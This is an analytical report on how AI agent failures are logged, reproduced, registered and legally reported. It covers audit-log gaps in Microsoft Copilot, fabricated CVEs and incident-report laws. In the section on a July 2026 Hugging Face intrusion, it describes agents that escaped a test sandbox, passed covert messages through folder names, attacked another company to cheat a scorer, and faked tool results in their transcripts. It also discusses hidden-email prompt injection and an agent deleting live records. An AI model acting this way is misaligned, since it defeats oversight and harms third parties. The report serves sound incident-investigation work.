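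In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents. It addresses delegation by proposing a project to show how organisations could use existing identity standards to identify agents, control their access and trace their actions to the person responsible. The paper invites comments and sets no requirements, so it doesn't supply the missing log fields.

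### The Copilot audit-log flaw

Even a well-designed log is misleading if the software sometimes fails to write to it. In July 2025 Zack Korman of Pistachio, a company that sells security training, was testing a product that relied on the audit log of Microsoft 365 Copilot. When Copilot summarises a file for someone, the log should show that it accessed the file on that person's behalf. Korman found that Copilot sometimes returned a file's contents without logging the access. As he explains in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, he could also make this happen deliberately by changing how he phrased a request.

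An employee preparing to join a competitor could therefore have read confidential files through Copilot without leaving the usual record. Accidental gaps may matter more, because ordinary users could cause them without knowing it and a company cannot count the missing entries. Korman could not show a screenshot of an accidental case because Copilot had shortened his chat history.

Even when the log worked, it recorded the access as a Copilot interaction rather than the usual file-access event. Korman thinks this is right, since the user did not open the file directly. But an investigator who searches only for file-access events will miss what people read through Copilot.

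Korman reported the flaw on 4 July. Microsoft told him on 2 August that a full fix would be out on the 17th and that he could publish from the 18th. It rated the flaw "important", not "critical", and issued no CVE identifier. According to Korman, Microsoft first explained that identifiers were for fixes customers had to install. When he pointed out that its published policy was different, Microsoft replied that it had issued no identifier because of the rating. On 14 August it told him it had no plans to inform customers.

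The second explanation matches Microsoft's policy for cloud services, under which the company commits to issuing identifiers for critical flaws. Korman accepts this but objects to the policy, because the criterion in the CVE rules is whether anyone other than the supplier needs to assess the risk. His objection is reasonable, since a hospital that relies on the log to show who read patient files needs to assess the risk even though it doesn't have to do anything to get the fix. But the CVE rules only recommend disclosure, so Microsoft was free to decline.

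The flaw was also older than Korman's report. heise online's *AI assistant* reports that Michael Bargury, founder of an AI start-up, had described the logging errors at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024. A customer checking its logs for the affected period would therefore have to go back at least a year, without a CVE Record to show when that period began.

The AI Incident Database lists Korman's post as a report, and OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) labels the case an incident because the malfunction led to a security risk that could cause harm. That reason sounds closer to the OECD's definition of a hazard. Korman had demonstrated the gap but did not report a case of someone using it to hide a theft.

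Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes a separate gap in the logging of changes to agents. In August 2025, Copilot Studio, the Microsoft product companies use to build their own agents, did not log four kinds of administrative action: changing an agent's authentication, changing its conversation logging, sharing it and publishing it. Someone with editing rights could have opened an agent to anonymous users, turned off its conversation logging, published the changes and then extracted data from outside. Anonymous use would not have produced a Copilot interaction entry either.

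Microsoft rated this flaw "important" too and was logging all four events by October. In November, Datadog Security Labs found that two were again missing some or all of the time. They were still missing in March 2026, although Microsoft's engineers said they could not reproduce the problem. The researchers had found the gaps by performing each documented action, waiting a day and looking for the entry. A company can run the same check on its own agents, and would need to repeat it after updates.

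### How far logs reconstructed the Hugging Face intrusion

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face left far more records than most agent failures do. The agents escaped their isolated environment while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and they attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, supplied the data and could remove confidential details from their report.

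Much of the activity passed through Artifactory, a store of software packages that OpenAI ran for its agents. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they left each other messages there in the names of folders they created.

| Record | What it helped establish | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Security alerts | Suspicious activity on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July | The early alerts did not reveal how important the message board was |
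| Copy of the message board | More than 70,000 messages and files | Agents also communicated elsewhere |
| About 1,300 agent transcripts | What agents did, with the reasoning they generated | Small gaps, and no times for individual actions |
| Files in an outside storage account | Which Hugging Face credentials the agents held | Covers what the agents stored there |
| Hugging Face's own findings | Signs of the same activity on the victim's side | Could not show what happened inside OpenAI |

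On 27 June, responders had already linked an alert to agents using Artifactory as an improvised message board, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. The record existed more than a week before the attack on Hugging Face, but nobody drew the right conclusion from it.

Matching details connected the two companies' investigations. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files preserved from an outside account that the agents had used for storage. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its own investigation. It had also seen the same outside account and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. Any one of these details could have had another explanation, but together they made a strong case for a connection.

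Identifying individual agents was harder because, before the July attack, many of OpenAI's test workloads shared one Artifactory credential, so the account name could not show which agent had acted. The same problem arose with support_bot, on a much smaller scale. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads on 5 and 6 July, but the agents found other ways to use the server.

To match messages with their authors, METR took 100 random messages and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. The investigators concluded that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90 per cent of it. The difference comes from gaps in the transcripts, partly because agents' environments had been reset. The transcripts had only approximate start and end times, so the investigators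 estimated when each action took place and checked their method against exact times for 20 tool calls.

OpenAI used these records to date the first command that an agent ran on a Hugging Face server to 16:07 UTC on 11 July. METR also places this step on that afternoon. OpenAI counted 41 affected production workers and found that the agents had downloaded four private code repositories. METR estimated that roughly 1,200 agents used the board and 700 took part in the attack.

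The reports differ on whether agents corrupted the logs. METR found false tool results in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent. In one, a command that should have printed a particular word appeared to return a different one. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests, though it could not exclude subtler ones. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The reports may refer to different logs, but OpenAI had supplied the transcripts that METR read. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publishing its own.

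METR's evidence gives investigators a specific reason not to treat a transcript as proof of what a tool returned. They can check the transcript against the log of the system that received the request. The support assistant's database log holds little detail, but the database writes it independently, so a deletion missing from the agent's log would still appear there. This check works only if the agent cannot change both logs. OpenAI copied the message board after agents had gained administrative access to the systems running Artifactory, so METR could not rule out that entries had been altered or deleted, although it thought this unlikely.

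### Why stated reasoning is weak evidence of cause

The transcripts included the agents' chains of thought, the text a model generates while working towards an answer. METR used them to conclude that the agents seemed to have carried out the attack mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could cheat it. Chains of thought are useful because the agents often wrote openly about deception in them. But like the Replit agent's explanation of its deletion, they may leave out something that influenced the action. In variant A, the assistant might write that the employee wants the customer table exported, when the request came only from the hidden email.

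Comparisons across many runs are better evidence because they don't depend on any agent's explanation. In OpenAI's internal tests, 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks (22 per cent) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. This supports the view that apparently impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat. It is still a correlation, since hard tasks also kept agents running longer.

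After the incident, OpenAI tested agents with the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT, and found that their tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. The support assistant's owner could go further with a similar experiment, replaying variant A with and without the stranger's email. If the attack succeeds in only 6 per cent of runs, this would take dozens of replays of each version. It would also require the exact prompt, the retrieved items and the same model version, so a company that had logged only the assistant's explanation could not run the test.

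### Log details missing from public records

Few outsiders get the access that METR had, and gaps in the Agent Incident Registry reflect this. Kumar and colleagues included a field for the tools an agent could use, but its value is unknown in all 487 records. For 390 records (80 per cent), the sources do not show whether a safeguard worked. The researchers also found too little information to analyse how much authority agents had.

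Registers list safeguards as unknown when a source doesn't mention them, because they may still have existed. A reader who finds a record of a deleted database therefore cannot tell whether the agent got past an approval step or never had one. The company's logs might show which happened, but news articles and security advisories seldom include them.

### Privacy, volume and retention

A log of full prompts contains whatever people typed and whatever the agent retrieved. In variant C, it would contain a second copy of the other customer's address. In variant A, recording the complete tool result would put all 48,210 customer rows in the log, where engineers who could not open the customer database might read them. For this reason, the OpenTelemetry conventions leave message content capture off unless a developer turns it on.

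The company could log row numbers instead of rows, which is enough to recognise variant C. For emails and documents, it could keep a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the contents. A hash can confirm that a saved email is the one the model read, but if the email is gone, nobody can recover the hidden instructions from the hash. A reasonable compromise is to store full contents separately for a short time, let few people read them, and preserve them when something looks wrong. The company can keep records of identities, tool calls and policy decisions for longer because they contain less personal data.

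The volume of logs is also a problem. Greptime explains that OpenTelemetry used to create a separate event for each message, so long conversations produced a large number of entries that were hard to search. Most of the transcripts METR examined were very long, often many millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). Even at one million tokens each, a person reading eight hours a day would need more than 20 years to read 1,300 transcripts.

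METR therefore had AI agents do much of the reading and used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI in six days. One agent missed a lot of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. When an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

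Deleting logs early reduces storage costs and the harm if someone steals them, although the law may require a minimum retention period. But the logs may be gone by the time someone discovers a failure. Microsoft disclosed the EchoLeak vulnerability in June 2025, five months after researchers reported it. A customer that kept logs for 90 days could then have searched back only to March, although the researchers had known by January that the attack worked.

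## What evidence a record requires

A company can log its own agent's failure without proving it to anyone, but the editors of a public register have to decide whether to believe a report. They seldom see the logs an investigator would want. Neither the CVE List nor the Agent Incident Registry requires an independent person to reproduce the failure. A CVE Record is a claim that a product has a flaw, which others can usually test, while an incident record may be a claim only that something happened once.

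### Judgement or quotation

Before assigning an identifier, a CNA should have "reasonable evidence" that a vulnerability exists, and it decides what counts as reasonable. The CVE Program expects CNAs to use their experience and judgement when a report is unclear. This works well when the CNA made the product, because its engineers can read the code and try the attack. A CNA of last resort often lacks that knowledge of the product. To save effort, the current rules also allow it to skip notifying a supplier that is not a CNA, although the supplier is usually best placed to spot a false report.

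For the Agent Incident Registry, Kumar and colleagues instead required each record to have at least one source they could retrieve, and a word-for-word quotation from it that established the event or the vulnerability. They preferred first-hand sources such as vendors, researchers, courts and regulators, but accepted a secondary report for a medium-confidence record if the original was unavailable. The registry has 457 high-confidence and 30 medium-confidence records. The researchers held back another 52 leads because they could not retrieve support for them.

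| Register or scheme | Evidence needed | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| CVE List | Reasonable evidence of a vulnerability | The CNA, using its own judgement |
| CVE pilot for AI companies | Reproducible evidence, a CWE entry and affected versions | A person, before the company assigns an identifier |
| Agent Incident Registry | A retrieved source and a supporting quotation | A curator and a second reviewer |

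Excluding the medium-confidence records changes the registry's main result little. Among generative systems that acted, the share of records with realized harm falls from 24 to 22 per cent. But Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a quotation proves only that a source made a claim. A stricter rule requiring reproduction would exclude the Replit deletion, because no outsider can repeat it under the original conditions.

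### Fifty-four invented vulnerabilities

In late July 2026, a new GitHub repository published dozens of advisories describing serious flaws, many of them in SQLite, a widely used database engine. Others concerned an image library and an audio library (Coopersmith, 2026, *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S*). Many of the advisories already had CVE identifiers. Berger (2026), in *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes*, reports that JFrog, a software security company, audited 55 of them and found 54 completely fabricated. The remaining advisory described a real bug, but its CVE metadata contained unverified details.

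Berger describes how JFrog's researchers tested six of the SQLite advisories. They compared each claim with the source code of the named version, then built SQLite in an isolated environment and ran the advisory's example attack with a tool that detects memory errors. One advisory placed its flaw at lines 3555 and 3575 of a file with only 2,706 lines. Another attributed its flaw to a function that SQLite's developers had not yet written when they released the named version. A third described a repair to a file that had not changed between the versions before and after the supposed repair. Three of the example attacks ran as ordinary queries and the other three failed as invalid input, so none triggered the supposed flaw.

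This is strong evidence about the six, but Berger gives only the overall result for the rest. JFrog also ran the advisories through a detector of AI-written text. That evidence is much weaker, but the case does not depend on it, because a report of a flaw in nonexistent code is false no matter who wrote it.

The records looked convincing to anyone who did not open the code. Two of the six had a severity score of 9.8, the same as the MOVEit flaw. Red Hat, which distributes and supports Linux software, gave one of them 10.0, then lowered it to 7.6 by the next day. On 28 July, Nair (2026) opened an entry for another on Red Hat's bug tracker. A colleague closed it less than five hours later, calling it and a related CVE "completely bogus reports".

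Hipp, SQLite's lead developer, writes in *Fake CVEs against SQLite* (2026) that MITRE never contacted the project about the reports. He complains that MITRE accepts CVEs without validation but requires validation before removing one. According to Coopersmith, MITRE appears to have rejected the whole batch on 30 July, the day JFrog published its analysis. If so, the genuine bug may have lost its identifier too. SQLite could become a CNA and decide first on future reports, but Hipp rejected the idea as too much process.

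Berger explains that no step in the system requires a working attack or a reproduced bug. The Agent Incident Registry's quotation rule would not solve this problem by itself, since a fabricated advisory is easy to retrieve and quote. Secondary reports can introduce further errors. Constantin (2026), in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*, describes JFrog's six examples as critical, but Berger's table lists three of them as only High.

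A false report about an AI system could be harder to expose than one about ordinary software. JFrog could show that a line of code did not exist, but there may be nothing as definite to check in a claim that an email once made an agent leak data. A tester who fails to repeat the leak may not be able to tell whether the report was invented or the failure is rare.

### Complaints about the volume of reports

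The CVE Program held its forum on vulnerabilities found with AI on the day JFrog published its findings. More than 700 people from 70 countries had registered. Some participants said they now received at least ten times as many reports as before, and complained of duplicates, false positives and ordinary bugs presented as vulnerabilities. Several said that obviously poor AI-written reports were disappearing, but that wrong ones now often looked professional and so took longer to reject.

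Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA described submissions with fabricated evidence and inflated severity scores. He wanted researchers to confirm a finding and supply a credible demonstration before submitting it. Jessy Ayala of the University of California, Irvine, presented MINT, a tool under development that checks whether the files and functions named in a report exist. Such a check could have caught several of the invented SQLite flaws before anyone assigned them identifiers.

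Not everyone thought quality had fallen. Some participants had seen better demonstrations recently, and others used AI to reproduce bugs and draft records. The survey is also weak evidence about the whole field, because nearly half the participants worked on receiving and validating reports, where the extra work is most noticeable, and the organisers treated the survey as a trial for a broader one.

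According to Infosecurity Magazine, CVE submissions in the first quarter of 2026 were a third higher than a year earlier, and one forecast puts the year's total at 96,000 CVEs. On 22 September, CISA published a framework for improving quality. It covers how the CVE programme is governed, who takes part, its technical systems, and the content of CVE Records.

The proposed measures include the timeliness of governance decisions, the number and diversity of active CNAs, the reliability of the programme's systems, the share of records that meet defined quality criteria, and how often records need correction after publication (SC Media, 2026). CISA set no targets or deadlines for any of them.

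The last two measures could easily miss fabricated flaws. A record can have every field filled in and still describe code that does not exist. A high correction rate might mean that CNAs publish careless records, or that they take complaints seriously. A better test would be to try to reproduce the flaws in a random sample of records.

GCVE's *AI-Assisted Vulnerability Information Annotation* (2026) defines optional fields for describing how a record was prepared. A publisher can state whether AI assisted with the text, substantially enriched it or generated it, and whether a person reviewed all, some or none of the result. The fields can also name the model. GCVE warns readers to treat them as signals of trust rather than guarantees, since the publisher describes its own work. The fields describe how a record was written, not whether the vulnerability involves AI, so a record of a vulnerability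 in an AI agent could still be labelled as written entirely by people.

### The pilot for AI companies

The CVE Program wants stronger evidence from companies in its Frontier AI Researcher pilot, which covers flaws that AI systems find, mostly in other suppliers' software. A company must provide reproducible evidence and have a person validate the finding. It must also cite a CWE entry, identify the product by its repository or download, and describe the affected versions in the most useful form it can, such as a range of releases.

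A company in the pilot must not assign an identifier if the product's supplier is already a CNA. Otherwise, it must tell the supplier that they may choose a CNA, and it can assign the identifier itself if no CNA has done so after 72 hours. It should also propose a fix where feasible. An attack that is technically possible should still not get an identifier if it works only in an unsupported installation or has no meaningful relevance to real-world security.

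The pilot is due to run for six months, after which the programme will decide whether to continue, change or end it. According to the CVE Program's minutes of 19 August, the Board reaffirmed that it operates within the existing CNA rules. The Board also asked a small group to review questions about scope, duplicate findings and credit.

Some of these requirements would also suit reports about failures of AI, but others would need changes:

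| Requirement | Flaw that AI finds in ordinary code | Failure of an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducible evidence | Usually an input that reliably triggers the flaw | The number of failures in a stated number of runs |
| Human validation | A person confirms the crash or leak | A person also checks what the user asked for and allowed |
| CWE entry | Often one coding mistake | Sometimes several defensible entries |
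| Product | A repository or download | Possibly a hosted service with neither |
| Affected versions | A range of releases | Versions of the software, model and instructions, or dates |

The programme also suggests questions that a company could ask its model when preparing a record, such as whether a setting that exposes the product to the attack is likely in practice, and whether the real problem is a function that should not have been available by default. These questions also apply to agents. For variant A, in which a stranger's email makes the assistant send out the customer table, they would be about the assistant's default permissions and whether it needs approval to send data.

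*Copilot or Culprit?* (2026) provides some evidence that good templates help with ordinary code. The researchers submitted 53 reports of bugs that AI had found through fuzzing (running a program on large numbers of unusual inputs). Every report included the tested version, the affected component, a minimal example, the commands to run it and the resulting error trace. People reproduced each failure on the latest version and disclosed the use of AI.

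Maintainers accepted 37 of the 39 reports on which they reached a definite verdict. The other 14 were unresolved, so the final acceptance rate for all 53 could be between 70 and 96 per cent. The researchers did not report a matching set of bugs without the template, so the template's contribution is unknown. The result is also weak evidence about failures that happen only sometimes, since a minimal example is most useful when it triggers the bug reliably.

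### A common report for AI flaws

Even a reporter with good evidence may have nowhere to send it. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36 per cent had no disclosure channel and only 18 per cent explicitly addressed AI security. A reporter might therefore have to guess whether a vendor would accept a report of prompt injection, or what evidence it would want.

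Longpre and co-authors proposed a standard AI flaw report in 2025 so that reporters would not have to start over with each recipient. *FLARE-AI* (2026) proposes an open-source reporting system to address the same problem. Its researchers surveyed 12 existing reporting systems and collected feedback from 49 experts at 32 organisations, including developers, security researchers and groups that coordinate disclosure. They found that reporters often do not know what to report or where, and that recipients rarely share reports with others who need them.

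Five recurring difficulties have been identified in reporting AI failures: finding the right channel, knowing what it covers, collecting useful information, coordinating several recipients, and guiding reporters in strict-liability cases. Under strict liability, someone can break the law without intending to, which matters if saving the evidence is itself an offence.

FLARE-AI classifies the flaw early and uses conditional questions to collect the information a recipient needs to assess it. Such a form could ask about tools and permissions for an agent failure but not for a biased image classifier. The reporter can then choose to send one machine-readable report to several developers and coordinators. For variant A, this could give the same evidence to the model's supplier and the maker of the connecting software, each of which might otherwise assume the other was responsible.

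A standard form reduces duplicated effort, but it doesn't make the recipient act. Because it makes submission easier, it could also increase the number of weak reports, which participants at the CVE forum were already complaining about. Asking early in the form whether the reporter has reproduced the failure would help, provided the form still accepts reports of accidents that nobody can safely reproduce.

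### Evidence for finding the cause

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, start with the information needed to explain an incident. They borrow from investigations in fields such as aviation, where an accident may have causes ranging from management decisions to one person's mistake. For agents, they distinguish three groups of causes:

- System factors are fixed across uses, such as training data, training methods, the developer's standing instructions and the surrounding software.
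- Contextual factors belong to the particular situation, such as an unclear task, excessive access to tools or a malicious email.
- Cognitive errors are observable failures to detect an input, interpret it, choose an action or carry it out. The researchers use this term without assuming that an agent has a human-like mind.

One incident can have causes from all three groups. In variant A, the stranger's email supplied the hidden instruction, the surrounding software failed to stop it, and the agent treated it as part of its task. Separating these causes helps investigators find more than one remedy.

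Ezell and colleagues also separate what belongs in an incident report from what developers and deployers should keep in case investigators ask for it. This protects private information while preserving the evidence.

| Information | Include in the report | Keep for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Relevant parts, with sensitive details removed | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and other components, with times and identifiers |
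| System documentation | Links to public documentation, exact model and system versions, and settings that are safe to share | Training details, test results, safeguards, and a log of changes for each version |
| Tool information | The tool's name, version, functions, instructions and access requirements | What the agent tried to do, what the tool returned, how the agent gained access, and the tool's state before and after |

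The tool's state is easy to overlook. In variant B, where the assistant deletes live customer records during a cleanup, that state would include the list of tables before the deletion.

Ezell and colleagues apply their framework to EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. The public record does not show whether the model failed to distinguish instructions hidden in an email from the user's request, or recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. To find out, the researchers would need the prompts at each step, the model's reasoning text, and documentation of Copilot's defences before and after the repair.

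Even the reasoning text is weak evidence of cause, so it might not settle the question. The researchers acknowledge this limit and say the science behind their cognitive categories is young. An investigator can be more confident that an email contained an instruction than that the agent misunderstood it.

Privacy is a more immediate obstacle. Ezell and colleagues found no secure system for sharing detailed incident data between organisations, and uncertainty about liability can discourage companies from documenting incidents. Public records have not supplied the missing data. METR's access to OpenAI's transcripts after the Hugging Face intrusion came much closer to meeting the framework's requirements, but it was arranged for one investigation.

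### How many runs are enough

Evidence about an agent often has to be a rate, because the same request can succeed on one run and fail on the next. Suppose engineers repeat the employee's request ten times, restoring the same copy of the database from variant B before each run. If the assistant deletes the live table in three runs, the observed failure rate is 30 per cent, but the true rate could be quite different.

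A Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the true rate. If p is the observed rate, n is the number of runs and z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence, the limits are:

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With three failures in ten runs, this becomes:

(0.300 + 0.192 ± 0.343) ÷ 1.384

The 95 per cent confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 11 to 60 per cent. If the experiment were repeated many times, roughly 95 per cent of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. The failure occurred more than once in the ten runs, but ten runs are too few to establish whether it happens in about one in nine requests or in more than half of them.

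The supplier then changes the model's instructions, and the engineers see no failures in ten new runs. If the true failure rate is r, the chance of ten clean runs is (1 − r)¹⁰. That chance is 5 per cent when r is about 26 per cent, so the test can rule out only higher rates with 95 per cent confidence. (The Wilson formula gives an upper limit of 28 per cent, because it is an approximation and allows for error in both directions.)

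The comparison between the two batches also gives the engineers only modest evidence that the change helped, and many researchers would want something stronger. If the change had no effect and three of the 20 runs failed by chance, all three failures would fall in the first batch about 10.5 per cent of the time.

Ruling out lower rates takes many more clean runs:

| Clean runs, with no failures | Failure rate ruled out with 95 per cent confidence |
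|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 49 | 6% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The figure of 299 is the smallest number of runs, n, for which 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05. A single failure would invalidate the result, and a test designed to allow for one would need 473 runs. Testers should choose the number in advance. An agent that fails 10 per cent of the time still has a 35 per cent chance of completing ten runs without a failure, so a supplier could keep repeating a short test and publish only the batch with no failures.

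Even a 1 per cent rate may be too high. If the assistant tidies the database once a month, it has an 11 per cent chance of deleting live records at least once in a year. An attacker can also try repeatedly, and an email that works 1 per cent of the time has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

These calculations assume that the runs are independent and have the same failure rate, and they apply only to the conditions tested. After 299 clean runs with one request, a differently worded request might still cause the deletion. For attacks, testers also need to vary the malicious text, since an attacker will look for wording that gets past the fix.

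Removing the assistant's permission to delete tables would need far less testing, since the database applies permissions in the same way on every run.

### When the model changes

This assumes that the tester can still use the system that failed. Ezell and colleagues recommend recording the exact model and system version, and settings such as temperature and the random seed, a number that determines the sequence of random choices. Investigators would also need the same surrounding software and any data the agent retrieved.

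A record needs more than the model's name, because a product's behavior can change with an update or new instructions. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it excessively flattering. OpenAI thought that several changes that each looked beneficial alone might together have caused the problem. The following month, a change to the standing instructions of Grok, xAI's chatbot, led it to raise a political topic in unrelated conversations. A tester who knew only which product had failed could easily run the wrong version and conclude that the original report was mistaken.

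If a supplier has withdrawn the old version, outsiders can no longer measure its failure rate. Testing the replacement shows whether users are still at risk, but even 299 clean runs would not disprove the original report. The register's editors must then rely on whatever people saved at the time. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default in 2025, and for up to two years after it detected a violation of its usage policies. Some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for no retention. If an accident is noticed after two months, the model version involved and the transcript might therefore both be gone.

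Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers keep logs longer when an agent does risky work, and extend the period once an investigation starts. They also propose secure programmes through which investigators could test the original system without receiving a copy of it. A supplier would have to preserve the old model and the software around it, which costs money, but it could limit this to versions involved in serious incidents.

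If the old model is no longer available, engineers can still use a saved tool call to test the surrounding safeguards, but they cannot use it to measure how often the model failed.

### What would count as proof for the assistant

For variant A, a researcher could build a copy of the assistant with invented customers and send it the stranger's email. A convincing report would include the email's full text (including the hidden part), the software's versions and settings, and how many attacks succeeded out of how many runs. A CNA should not reject the report because of a low success rate, since the stranger can send more emails. The settings matter more, because whether the flaw qualifies for an identifier can depend on them.

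That experiment would show that the attack is possible, but it would not prove that anyone stole this company's data. To prove the theft, an investigator would need the original email and a record of the message that sent the customer table out. The Agent Incident Registry requires less evidence and could accept a quotation from the company's public statement.

A public statement could also be enough to put variant B in the Agent Incident Registry. More evidence would probably not get variant B a CVE identifier, because the obstacle is the definition of a vulnerability. The company itself has more reason to run repeated tests, since it needs to know whether its fix works before it gives the assistant access to the live database again.

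Variant C, where a customer receives another customer's address, may be the easiest to reproduce. A tester can create two customers with the same surname, ask about one customer's order and check which rows the assistant can read. A single query that returns both customers' rows shows that the access restriction is missing. Measuring how often the leak reaches a customer would take repeated runs, because the model might quote the wrong address only occasionally.

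The customer who received the reply may hold the only evidence outside the company that the original leak happened, and publishing it in full would expose the other customer's address again. She could publish a copy with the address removed and send the complete message privately to the company or an investigator. A register that accepts only public sources would then have to rely on her redacted copy or on the company to confirm the leak.

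## Reports that the law requires after an AI failure

Public registers depend mostly on voluntary reports, but several laws require companies to report certain failures to an authority within a fixed time. These reports form separate registers, which regulators hold and outsiders can rarely search.

Laws differ in what triggers a required report. The EU's AI Act mainly requires reports of serious harm. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act usually requires them for attacks on a product, and its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires them for the exposure or loss of personal data. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act focus on the risk of catastrophe.

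| Duty | Trigger | Who tells whom | First deadline | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | A serious incident | The system's provider tells a national authority or the EU's AI Office | 2, 10 or 15 days | Disputable until December 2027 |
| AI Act, largest models | A serious incident | The model's provider tells the AI Office | "Without undue delay" | Since August 2025 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | An exploited vulnerability or a severe security incident | The manufacturer tells a national response team and ENISA | 24 hours | Since 11 September 2026 |
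| GDPR | A personal data breach, unless risk to people is unlikely | The organisation responsible for the data tells the data protection authority | 72 hours | Since May 2018 |
| SB 53 | A critical safety incident | The model's developer tells California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | The model's developer tells a New York state office | 72 hours | From January 2027 |

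### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The AI Act has its strictest rules for high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Under Article 73, the provider (the company that markets the system under its own name) must report any serious incident, whether or not an attacker was involved. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

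The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider to report as soon as it establishes that the system caused or probably caused the incident, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes, which helps to preserve the version that failed.

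The authority must act within seven days of receiving the report. Its measures can include a product recall, as the law firm Latham & Watkins explains in *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*. A provider therefore has some reason to decide that an ambiguous event was not a serious incident.

The Act also requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lives. Providers and deployers (the organisations that use the systems) must keep any logs they control for at least six months. That would have covered the five months between Microsoft learning of EchoLeak and its customers learning of it, although an office assistant like Copilot is not normally high-risk. The Act lists exact log fields only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces. It does not specify whether an agent's log must include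 the prompt, the retrieved email or the identity of the person using a shared account.

These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed most of them in July with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

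The logging duties have been postponed, but it is less clear whether the reporting duty in Article 73 has been. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, an unofficial copy of the amended dates, shows that the EU deferred only the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, which has applied since 2 August 2026, so on a literal reading companies must already report. But the deferred sections contain the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so it is hard to see which companies the duty could apply to. Another provision exempts high-risk systems already on the market when Chapter III takes effect, unless their design later changes significantly. Article 73 therefore probably requires no reports before December 2027.

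Official guidance on Article 73 could settle the question, but the Commission missed the Act's deadline of 2 August 2025 for issuing it. The Commission published a draft that September (European Commission, *AI Act*, 2025), and Latvijas Banka still listed it as a draft in August 2026.

### The largest general-purpose models

Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty, now in force, to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. This duty, set out in Article 55, applies to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

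Article 55 sets no reporting deadline in days, but a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 does. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused to. Signatories agree to report a disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten and other serious harm within 15. The cybersecurity category includes theft of a model's weights and a model copying its own weights elsewhere. Reports should describe the chain of events, the harm and the model involved, and include a root cause analysis. Signatories update an unresolved case at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

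### Exploited products and exposed personal data

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software sold in the EU. Most of it will apply from December 2027, but the reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. Manufacturers must report a vulnerability in their product once they have reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it in a system without the owner's permission. They must also report severe incidents that affect the product's security, such as an attacker inserting malicious code into its updates.

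The manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware, and a fuller notice within 72 hours that describes the product, the exploit and any measures users can take. For an exploited vulnerability, it must also send a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. It does not have to report a flaw that researchers find and demonstrate in good faith. Even if the duty had existed in 2025, Microsoft would not have had to report EchoLeak as an exploited vulnerability, because it knew of no customer who had been attacked. The Act also largely excludes services that people use only through a browser.

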